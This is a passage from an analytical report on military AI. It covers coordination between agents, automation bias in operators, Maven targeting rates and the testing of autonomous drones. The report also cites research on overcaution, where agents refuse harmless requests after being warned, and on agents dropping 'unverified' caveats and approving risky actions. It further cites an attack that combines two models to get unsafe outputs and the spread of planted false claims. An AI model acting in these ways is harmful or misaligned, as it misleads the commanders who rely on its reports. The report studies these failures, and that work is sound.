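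Thomasmeyer, St. John and colleagues propose a further remedy for military ground robots in *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture*. The government would require one architecture and give manufacturers working baseline software that complies with it. A small firm could then build on that software and focus on the part it does best, while remaining responsible for the final product. But a flaw in the baseline may end up in every company's product.

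The case for a mandate is strongest where variety has no value, as with the meaning of "altitude". Armies may benefit a great deal from competing ways to search a valley. A-GRA roughly follows this division by fixing the interface and leaving tactics to the companies. Some behaviour also needs common rules, such as which of two drones gives way and where each one goes when its link fails, because other units have to plan around it.

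For older aircraft, the Air Force's 2025 slides allow a small open section inside a closed system, or even a sealed component, depending on the return over the aircraft's life. Rebuilding a fighter's software to suit a new standard could cost more than competition would save.

### Is integration scarcer than money?

McLean argues that the US military's greatest risk in linking its forces is "not a funding gap but an integration gap". Current contracts support the claim that funding is not the main problem. Maven's contract ceiling is $1.3 billion, and a $10 billion Army agreement with Palantir combines 75 earlier contracts. McLean wants comparatively cheap fixes: a single registry of standards and data models, standards that software can read, and operational tests that keep up with monthly updates. If these are still missing after so much spending, the more likely obstacle is that nobody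 with authority has ordered them.

The argument also relies on Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of connected systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If one cannot connect, 36 pairs remain, so losing a tenth of the systems removes a fifth of the pairs. But the law treats every pair as equally useful, and the crews of the Apache and the Shadow got so little from their connection that they gave it up.

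McLean's evidence comes mostly from experience with command software, which companies can copy at almost no cost once it is finished. Small drones can't be copied that way. Steckler agrees that "money does not solve everything" and calls integration possibly the most challenging step, but also finds that the United States cannot yet build drones in large numbers without Chinese batteries and other parts. Neither a larger budget nor a better interface would quickly produce those parts, and an army with too few drones will face that shortage before it learns how well they work together.

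## Agents that pass work to other agents and across alliances

Standards for uncrewed vehicles define in advance what messages may contain. Agents that pass work to other agents often lack such standards. Instead, one agent writes a request in ordinary language during the mission, and another has to interpret it.

This example adapts a case from Richard and colleagues, with invented times. A planning agent must prepare an air strike on a radar site for Thursday. It delegates supply, strike and surveillance to three other agents, and each returns a sound plan.

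| Agent | Plan for Thursday | What the plan assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Fuel reaches the forward airfield at 06:00 | The strike is in the evening |
| Strike | Aircraft take off at 04:00, in darkness | The fuel arrives on Wednesday |
| Surveillance | A drone checks the target from 07:00, once the fog lifts | The strike is at midday |

Together, the plans have the aircraft taking off two hours before their fuel arrives and three hours before the drone checks the target.

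The planning agent may give the strike time as "early on Thursday" in one run and "Thursday, weather permitting" in the next. With a fixed specification, designers would have defined a field for the time, and testers could have tried early, late and missing values. Without one, the strike agent may do well on requests that testers wrote but receive different ones from the planning agent. Richard and colleagues add that staff officers used to coordinate such plans themselves, and that their exchanges also served as a check, which is lost when the planning agent takes over.

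### Sound plans that contradict each other

The best evidence on such contradictions comes from programming, where tests can show whether two pieces of work fit together. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) had a model write code that relied on an existing function while a script changed that function, for example by renaming it. The model could not see the change. Each piece passed its tests alone and the two merged without a visible conflict, but the combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. Giving the model a short, accurate message about the change made the combination work in 89 of the 108.

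The researchers built the conflict into these tasks, so the results show how the failure works, but the rate of 105 in 108 is little guide to how common it is. In 834 runs on pairs of real changes that developers had already reviewed and accepted, only one failed this way, probably because review had removed most conflicts. A plan that agents assemble in minutes is closer to unreviewed work, and the failure rate for unreviewed work is still unknown.

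Agents may coordinate poorly even when they can message each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a feature to the same program and could message its partner. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Messaging reduced conflicts when the code was merged but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, did not do what they had promised, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

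The messages in Xia and colleagues' experiment may have helped so much more because they were complete and described finished work. The supply agent learns little from "Supporting the strike early Thursday", whereas "take-off at 04:00, fuel needed by 02:00" would have changed its plan. Newer models may coordinate better than those in CooperBench, which are more than a year old.

### Behaviour that no agent shows alone

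Testers can trace a contradiction to the plans that cause it, but some group behaviour has no such source. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents met repeatedly in pairs and had to agree on a name for something. They appeared unbiased at their first meeting, but came to share a preference for particular names as they built up different memories of their encounters.

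The three planning agents could similarly come to favour one supply road because earlier plans that used it had been compatible with one another. Testing each agent with an empty memory would not reveal the habit, but an enemy watching the road might notice it.

Richard and colleagues cite a more direct measurement, a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. An attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Because the attacker chose the combination deliberately, it does not show how often a combination of military agents would become unsafe without an attacker.

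### Errors that gain authority

Suppose the surveillance agent reports that a bridge on the supply road is "probably open". The planning agent shortens this to "bridge open", and the supply agent sends the fuel that way. Nobody has checked the bridge, but the claim now looks like an established fact.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how often ordinary processing removes warnings from claims. Language models that summarised a claim marked "unverified" lost the warning's meaning in 10–13% of outputs. Models that compressed claims into memory notes lost it in 36–90%. When claims passed through both steps, the agent making the final decision approved 57–81% of risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the warning was intact. Hu wrote the 40 risky actions by hand and used small models, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems. Agents that saw the warning also refused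 47–100% of harmless requests.

This problem can occur without an adversary. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory products conversations that mentioned an employee's administrator rights. The employee later lost those rights, but in a session the products never received. Both products stored the old claim as a plain fact, and an agent relying on them wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the conversation included the correction, the agent granted none.

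Kwon found that agents responded more to how confident a claim sounded than to its source. Tagging the memory "unverified" did not work reliably, and telling agents to distrust the memory made them refuse to decide even when it was correct. When agents could check the memory against a staff directory, none of the three models tested made wrong grants. But that directory was always right, whereas an army's inventory may be as out of date as the agent's memory.

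### How the wiring changes the result

How far an error spreads also depends on which agents communicate with each other. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. By the end, the claim had reached all agents in a star (where messages pass through a central agent), 98% in a mesh (where agents communicate directly with one another) and 92% in a chain.

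The mesh result is surprising at first, because a single message there had only an estimated 37% chance of persuading its recipient, compared with 92% in the chain. But an agent in a mesh can hear the same claim from several others. If *k* of them repeat it, and each has an independent chance of persuading the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a round is

1 − (1 − 0.37)ᵏ,

which is 84% for four agents.

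The way agents are connected also affects how well they do the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, a central coordinator with several helpers raised the success rate from 35% for a single agent to 63%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the same arrangement lowered the success rate from 57% to 28%. Helpers that did not communicate at all succeeded on 17% of these planning tasks.

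Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, but this figure measures extra work caused by poor coordination. The factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3 across the arrangements when measured by failed tasks.

For the strike plan, agents can study roads, weather and the target in parallel, but the timetable depends on all their findings, so a single agent should probably write it.

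Small differences between coordination designs may be due to chance. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran 100 customer-service tasks with and without a feature that warns agents about earlier failures. On the first attempt there were no failures to share, so the two versions should have performed alike. One did 10 percentage points better in the first series, and they tied in the second. The pooled difference was 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12. Seven of ten published gains from coordination designs were smaller than the interval's 12-point upper limit.

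Richard and colleagues cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's comparison as showing that seven of ten designs had effects smaller than run-to-run noise, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call it "not a verdict" on the designs. The ten results come from eight papers, which used different models, tasks and units of measurement. One design, Reflexion, gained 11 points on one benchmark and 22 on another, and only the larger gain exceeds the noise. In a smaller trial on airline tasks, the noise was close to zero.

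A programme therefore has to measure the noise on its own tasks. They calculate that detecting a 10-point gain on the customer-service tasks takes about 250 tasks, each run both ways, and that detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,000. The differences of nearly 30 points that Kim and colleagues reported are much harder to attribute to chance.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two open protocols supply part of the missing specification. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, standardises how an agent finds and uses tools. A server lists each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs, and the agent sends its request in that format. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, covers exchanges between agents. Each agent publishes a card describing its skills, and other agents can send it tasks, follow their progress and collect the results.

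With these protocols, the planning agent could reach another company's surveillance agent without custom translation software. But three questions about the answer would remain.

| Question | What the protocols can carry | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A time in a valid format | Whether it is the time of take-off or of impact |
| Authority | Permission to use a service | Whether a commander approved this request |
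| Identity | Credentials for a program or its owner | Which model version, memory and officer are behind the answer |

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's shared record of failures conformed to the MCP standard. On the second attempt, when the record could have helped, agents succeeded 54% of the time both with and without it. The test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but conforming to the standard did not guarantee one.

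Military agents also have to connect to older standards, such as those for tactical data links. In an article for the Modern War Institute, McLean wants agent frameworks to use machine-readable versions of these standards "in due time", but warns that asking a chatbot to convert the existing PDFs does not produce them. An agent might read "altitude" correctly in one conversion but lose the reference point it is measured from in the next.

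### When the agents belong to different countries

In a coalition, the three agents might belong to three countries. The strike agent's country may allow an attack as soon as software identifies the radar, while the surveillance agent's country requires an officer to review the images first. Classification rules may let the surveillance agent share its conclusion but not the images. Each country's officers can approve only their own country's part of the plan.

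Kreps (2025) reports in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO officials at Naval Air Station Sigonella in Italy acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems. Kreps imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance feed, one of which fires on the software's recommendation while the other waits for human review. In this scenario, the strike is late and the teams duplicate each other's surveillance. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often or how badly allied plans diverge.

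Kreps writes that militaries now use NATO and US exercises to test AI that identifies targets and combines data. At Talisman Sabre 2025, a US–Australian exercise with other allies, forces used BigBear.ai's ConductorOS to combine sensor data during live-fire and amphibious operations. Such exercises let operators find problems early, but Kreps cautions that they may overstate readiness if they lack the stress and unpredictability of facing a real enemy.

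Kreps wants allies to adopt common confidence thresholds, so that high confidence could permit immediate action, medium would require human review and low would require more information. But the same confidence score can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different systems. If one country's software is right 95% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and another's is right 75% of the time, a shared threshold of 90% gives error rates of 5% and 25%. Kreps also suggests giving several units identical inputs in exercises and comparing their responses, which could reveal this difference in accuracy if the organisers know the right answers.

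Secrecy about sources can make weak evidence look strong. If two countries pass on the same intercepted call without naming the source, the planning agent would count it as two confirmations. A shared reference number for each source could expose the overlap without identifying the source, although some intelligence services may think even that reveals too much.

Responsibility is harder to settle. Richard and colleagues point out that connecting a national system to a coalition agent changes what each nation answers for, even though it looks like a technical step. In the strike example, all three countries could show that their own plans were sound, because the fault arose when the planning agent combined them. If decisions stay in national chains of command, the country that launches the aircraft makes the final choice, perhaps based on a summary it cannot check. The coalition could name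 one officer to answer for the combined plan and require each country to approve that plan as well as its own part. This would take time, but people reviewing the whole timetable could notice the missing fuel.

### Messages, vocabularies, records and limits

The timetable conflict is the easiest failure to prevent. The planning agent can set the strike time before delegating any work and send it as a fixed field that each agent must accept or reject. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats coordination among coding agents as a scheduling problem to solve in advance. It judges success by whether the merged program works rather than by the agents' own reports. For the strike plan, ordinary scheduling software could check that the fuel and the drone both arrive before take-off.

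Structured messages can still carry false information. If the supply agent promises fuel by 02:00 and no truck can get there in time, the message still passes every format check. A badly designed format can also add errors. If the only choices for a bridge are "open" and "closed", the agent cannot report that it is probably open. The message therefore needs fields for confidence, source and whether anyone has checked the claim. Hu recommends attaching such a status to the claim as data, so that it does not depend on each agent repeating a phrase.

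A shared vocabulary can settle whether "strike time" means take-off or impact. Agents also need the same current values, which are hard to maintain when links keep failing. McLean describes conflict-free replicated data types, which let several users edit their own copies of data and merge them later with little risk that the copies diverge. The technique is central to Anduril's three-year, $100 million data-sharing pilot for the Pentagon. It can give every agent the same timetable, but it can't determine whether that timetable is feasible.

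Records of where claims came from help with errors that have already spread. Xie and colleagues added a layer that traced each claim through the agents' messages and intervened when a false one began to spread. It prevented a final false consensus in at least 89% of runs, a large improvement, though about one run in nine could still end in one. In a coalition, the layer could trace a claim only as far as each country's secrecy rules allowed.

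Limits on delegation keep the group of agents small enough to follow. If every agent may recruit three others, three rounds of delegation add 39 agents to the original. A programme could allow only one round, prevent agents from granting permissions they do not hold themselves, and end all permissions with the mission. Richard and colleagues describe emerging protocols that would record who gave authority to whom and whether the recipient completed the task. Limiting delegation slows the work, because a surveillance agent that needs a weather forecast would have to ask the planning agent instead of starting a helper. The delay matters little when a strike is days away, but it matters more for a network-defence agent that may have only seconds to respond.

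## Operators' trust and their ability to supervise

When a network agent has only seconds to respond, the watch officer has to decide in advance how far to rely on it. Raising the officer's trust will not always improve the results. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time on familiar traffic but 50% on a newly attached unit's, works with an officer who alone would be right 80% of the time on both. If both kinds of traffic are equally common, the officer will be right 70% of the time by always following the agent, 80% by never following it, and 85% by following it only on familiar traffic. An officer who already follows it only on familiar traffic would therefore do worse by trusting it more.

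In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See describe trust as an attitude. People trust a person or machine when they expect it to help them reach a goal, in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on workload, self-confidence and time as well as trust. An officer with forty alerts waiting may approve everything an agent proposes despite distrusting it. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that operators trust an agent, and it is no evidence that the agent deserves their trust.

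Miscalibrated trust leads operators to over-rely on an agent when it is too high and to reject help they could use when it is too low. Lee and See add that trust should vary by function and situation. If an agent is right 70% of the time on average, an officer who expects that rate on all traffic still cannot tell when to follow the agent.

Trust in a system can rest on three grounds: what it has achieved so far, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these is more fragile. Operators of a language-model agent have little access to how it works, since even the model's developers cannot fully interpret it. They therefore depend heavily on its track record, which becomes less reliable as evidence whenever developers retrain the agent.

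### Over-reliance and under-use in war

In two accidents in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An error in an automated decision aid led to a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of defaulting to automated settings made it easier for the failures to continue. The crews relied too much on the system, as their organisation had taught them to, so warning individual operators about overtrust would have left the default in place.

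Steckler describes a possible case of under-use, based on a defence official's account. In 2024, during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. But the delay was a mistake only if the new software would have served the ship better than the old, and the account omits what the update did and how well it worked. A captain with no evidence that the update was better had good reason to wait during combat.

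Even a well-known accident can be hard to classify. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call this under-use in *What is Human in Judgment?*, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Kreps writes that Aegis misidentified the aircraft, but also that investigators found the system had performed as designed and that operators under stress had misread ambiguous signals. More trust in Aegis would have saved the airliner if Kahn and colleagues are right, but if the signals were ambiguous, the crew first needed a display they could read correctly under pressure.

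### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance in an online experiment with 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

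Participants with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice most, changing their answers 25% of the time after receiving it. The rate was 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

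These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than over-reliance. The participants also did little better than chance during practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is good evidence that the public's openness to AI advice varies with background, but much weaker evidence about radar crews, who have trained for the task and have reason to trust their own judgment.

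### Two hundred and thirty-six cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They looked for errors in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
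|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, age and sex.

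The last row probably overstates how often people rejected useful advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, nearly all of them, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds did not reject any advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

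They describe the study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, in a military population. Earlier work with cadets, such as Lushenko and Sparrow's, examined attitudes. The study cannot show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians, because the cadets volunteered, all came from one American academy, and took the test three years after the civilians, who lived in nine countries.

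The test also left out much of what makes combat difficult, including fatigue and danger. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time. A deployed system should be right far more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Because the test covered only bad advice, it could not show how often a cadet would miss an enemy aircraft because the system raised no alarm. A crew that has watched a good system work for months could do considerably worse than 8%.

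### A picture, authority and time

Unlike the cadets, who judged a single image, a supervisor has to follow a process. Richard and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments with different degrees of automation. As machines took over more of the work, people performed better in routine operation and often had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. Agent Network, which gives commanders a set of options, is close to the boundary between the two. The experiments predate language-model agents, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a modern headquarters.

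A supervisor needs to know what the agent is doing, what it will probably do next and where it performs badly. This is difficult when the agent's notes mix observations with guesses. For example, the agent observed a nightly transfer and recorded it as a routine backup, which was a guess.

The supervisor also needs authority to intervene. An officer who can pause the agent but has to call headquarters before reversing a block can prevent further mistakes, but can't immediately correct one the agent has already made. Authority can also be weak in practice if commanders praise fast approvals and question every refusal.

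Time is often the hardest of these to provide. Richard and colleagues report that in studies of people supervising remote or multiple vehicles, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. People who only monitor a system notice failures later, and then have to work out what it was doing before they can act. If that takes the officer 90 seconds and the agent carries out its decisions after 30, the officer can't judge a decision in time to veto it. Making the agent wait for approval would solve this, but it would also give the attacker more time.

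### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can control the fan-out. They estimate it from the neglect time, which is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions or put it right:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

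If a drone can search unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the estimate is 10/2 + 1 = 6 drones. The operator spends two minutes on each drone and returns to the first just as its ten minutes run out.

The result is best treated as an upper limit. If the operator needs an extra minute each time to recall what a drone was doing, the interaction time rises to three minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3, so one person can handle four drones. If jamming also cuts the neglect time to four minutes, the fan-out falls to 2.3, and an operator who launched six drones can handle only two of them. The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If a jammer affects all six at once, the last drone waits ten minutes for help, even if each interaction takes only the original two minutes.

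Neglect time, the period a drone can be left unattended, depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. A drone with an automatic override may fly for an hour without hitting anything, but be searching the wrong valley after five minutes. A programme that bases its calculation on the hour will assign far too many drones to each operator. Better software can create a similar problem by lengthening the neglect time. Operators then get more drones, know less about each one, and are slower to step in when something goes wrong.

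### Five thousand targets a day

With software agents, the supervisor's workload depends on how much the software produces. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) as saying that the US military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, that software that recognises objects in images raised this to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces reports of the tenfold and fivefold gains to an anonymous NGA official in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

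The table shows how much human work these rates would require if a reviewer spent five minutes on each target. The five minutes are an assumption, not a reported figure.

| Rate | Targets a day | Reviewer-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before image recognition | Under 100 | Up to 8 |
| Average strikes, first 38 days of the Iran war | About 342 | 29 |
| With image recognition | 1,000 | 83 |
| With a language model added | 5,000 | 417 |

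At the highest rate, about 35 people would have to review targets for 12 hours a day without a break. The total review time would be 83 hours if each target took one minute and 1,667 hours if each took 20 minutes.

The Army hopes to use far fewer people for targeting. CSIS cites an assessment that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts would have just under three minutes for each of 5,000 targets, though nobody has reported that a cell of that size handled so many. MeriTalk quoted the NGA's director as saying that Army leaders want units to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision.

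CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, mainly because it gathers data that analysts used to collect by hand. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, this means that removing all of the gathering would let the same staff analyse about 33 times as many targets with the same care. But the reported rise is at least fiftyfold, so either more people now do the analysis, the software does some of the judging, or each target gets about a third less analysis. This is only a rough check, because Cukor's figure is informal and the official may not have counted targets in the same way at each stage. An error rate for reviewed targets would be better evidence, but CSIS does not give one.

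The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its strikes on Iran and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, which is fewer than 5,000 a day. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the pace on the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI", although commanders have said that they use AI tools. Steckler writes that a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation, but does not establish that software or hurried review contributed. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum time for that judgment.

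### Explanations and confidence displays

Evidence is mixed on whether having an agent explain itself helps operators supervise it. Richard and colleagues found that showing people more of how automation works tends to improve their awareness and performance, though some displays add mental effort and the effects vary between tasks. Explanations can increase over-reliance if they are hard to follow or simply make the advice sound more plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs led people to check the output for themselves.

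If the network agent writes a fluent paragraph on why a transfer is a routine backup, it may persuade the officer without helping them judge whether the explanation is true. A link to the maintenance notice, shown beside the server's traffic, would let the officer see whether the traffic matches the notice. But every check adds to the interaction time. If it rises from one minute to two, an officer who could supervise five agents, each with a neglect time of four minutes, can supervise only three.

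A confidence display takes less time to read, and the cadets' results suggest that people can respond to such information. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to the description but gained nothing from it. An inaccurate display could therefore do the most harm to operators who pay attention to it.

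### Training and records of rejected advice

Training may help operators supervise AI agents, but a short course could at first make them worse at it. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, people with a moderate AI background relied on the AI more than people with almost none. But this compares different people rather than following the same people through a course. A stronger test would randomly assign half of a group of units to practise with an agent that sometimes fails, then compare how many of its errors each half catches.

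Choosing sceptical operators may not improve supervision. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. One explanation they suggest is that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject the agent's advice and why. When operators approve almost everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions. Suppose the agent is wrong in 5% of cases and the operator approves 99% of its recommendations. Out of every 100 recommendations, the operator rejects only one, and so approves at least four of the five wrong ones. The approval rate alone is not enough to detect this, because it rises both when the agent improves and when operators stop reading the recommendations.

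A higher rejection rate does not necessarily mean better supervision, so commanders need to know both the share of errors that an officer catches and the share of good advice that the officer turns down. Suppose the organisers of an exercise plant eight errors among 200 otherwise sound recommendations. One officer rejects only those eight, while another rejects eight sound recommendations and approves all the errors. Both have a rejection rate of 4%. Planting errors lets organisers measure both shares in an exercise, but would be dangerous on a live network.

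In real operations, reviewers have to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Kreps wants every recommendation to include the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence. With that record, reviewers can tell whether an officer overlooked a warning or never received one, and whether errors became more common after an update.

### Cognitive fit or reliability first?

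Pfaff (2026), who heads a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armed forces put too much weight on whether an AI model is reliable. Pfaff accepts reliability as the standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check the answer and retrain the model. But nobody can know beforehand whether a plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions is right, and the result may not settle the question. The best available plan may still fail, and a plan may succeed even though it rested on a false pattern in the data.

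Pfaff calls the first kind of problem a puzzle, which more data can solve, and the second a mystery, which has no objectively correct solution. The distinction comes from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. For mysteries, Pfaff says commanders should judge the "cognitive fit" of the whole team of people and machines, based on whether it picks up what matters in its surroundings, produces plausible explanations, and revises them when events prove them wrong. They would repeat this assessment in every decision cycle, because the team may stop being a good fit as battlefield conditions change.

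Pfaff also discusses a claim by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Whether this is true depends on how quickly operators' attention falls as reliability improves. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and operators catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of its outputs are uncaught errors. A second system is wrong only 3% of the time, but its operators pay less attention and catch only 20% of its errors. Its rate of uncaught errors is 2.4%, which makes it more dangerous than the first. If the second system were wrong only 1% of the time, the rate would be 0.8%, and it would be safer than the first even with inattentive operators. It may still do more harm in total if it makes more decisions. At 100 decisions a day, a rate of 2% means two uncaught errors, while at 5,000 a day, 0.8% means 40.

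One argument for putting reliability first is that fit is hard to judge without it. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined level of performance. If a staff does not know how often its agent misreads a report, it cannot tell whether a surprising forecast reflects a change in the enemy or an error by the agent. Plans also contain many puzzles, which are questions with a right answer, such as whether the fuel will arrive before take-off. An agent that often gets these wrong should not be planning the strike. Staffs can even check forecasts of intent to some extent by looking at many of them together. If an agent gives a 70% chance to each of 100 enemy moves and only 40 of them happen, its forecasts are overconfident, whatever the merits of any single one.

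Pfaff is nevertheless right that a good score on such checks would not be enough. An agent could report every fact correctly and still leave the staff committed to a plan that the enemy has made obsolete. However, the proposal sets no threshold for good fit, so two commanders could watch the same team and disagree about whether its fit was good. Exercises could measure part of this. Organisers could change the enemy's objective halfway through without announcing it, and time how long staffs with and without the agent take to notice and revise their plans. If the staffs with the agent produce plans faster but take longer to notice the change, the agent has made them less able to adapt.

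## How agents are tested before and after fielding

An exercise of that kind needs a finished agent and a trained staff. Most testing comes earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. The UK Ministry of Defence takes a similarly broad view of testing in its January 2026 paper, *Future Advantage Through Evaluation*. Richard and colleagues summarise test and evaluation in the paper as gathering evidence to understand and improve a system, as well as to show that it is safe and fit for purpose.

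### One drone, five stages

Suppose an army is buying a drone that searches an area by itself and reports the vehicles it finds. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for testing it under combat-like conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on the earlier stages and warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or untestable. For example, testers can measure whether the drone meets a requirement to "find 90% of trucks within 20 minutes", but not one to "search the area thoroughly".

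Component tests examine the recognition model alone. Testers show it thousands of labelled images and count its mistakes. The manual requires a set of test images that the developers never see and that shares no image with their own sets. A model that is right on 98% of the images it trained on and 80% of new ones would score 89% if half the test images came from the training data. The hidden set must also include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Component tests are easy to repeat and show which vehicles the model confuses, but not whether the drone will fly to the right place to see a vehicle.

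Simulation combines the model with the flight and search software. Testers can run thousands of missions overnight and try failures that would destroy a real drone. If the simulator predicts success in 95% of missions but the drone succeeds in only 30 of its first 40 real flights, the simulator must be omitting something, because chance would almost never produce such a gap. Running more simulated missions would not correct the omission, which might be a jammer that interrupts the link for half a second at a time.

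Hardware trials reveal problems that nobody modelled, such as vibration that blurs the camera's images. One of the guidebook's methods is to test the new software on a surrogate platform, meaning another vehicle, as DARPA did with its agents on the X-62A. Another is cognitive instrumentation, which records what the software perceives and decides. Without this record, testers who see the drone turn away from a convoy can't tell whether it missed the trucks or gave another area priority. But real flights are expensive, and the maker's engineers may know how to avoid the drone's weaknesses.

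In operational tests, ordinary troops use the drone. Steckler notes that US law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment suits "typical military users". Under the manual, testers assess whether users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected. They also attack the system with poisoned data and deceptive inputs. These tests can expose a problem like the Shadow's slow launch, which a test of the drone alone might miss. But they are short compared with years of service, so rare failures may not appear.

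Monitoring an agent in service covers its behaviour against the real enemy and in real weather. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, and testers must support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. The main difficulty is that nobody records the correct answers during a war. If a drone reports 12 trucks and nobody checks, any mistake stays unknown. Monitoring can still detect changes in the drone's images or reports, but some failures will harm a unit before anyone notices them.

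### Which systems the rules leave out

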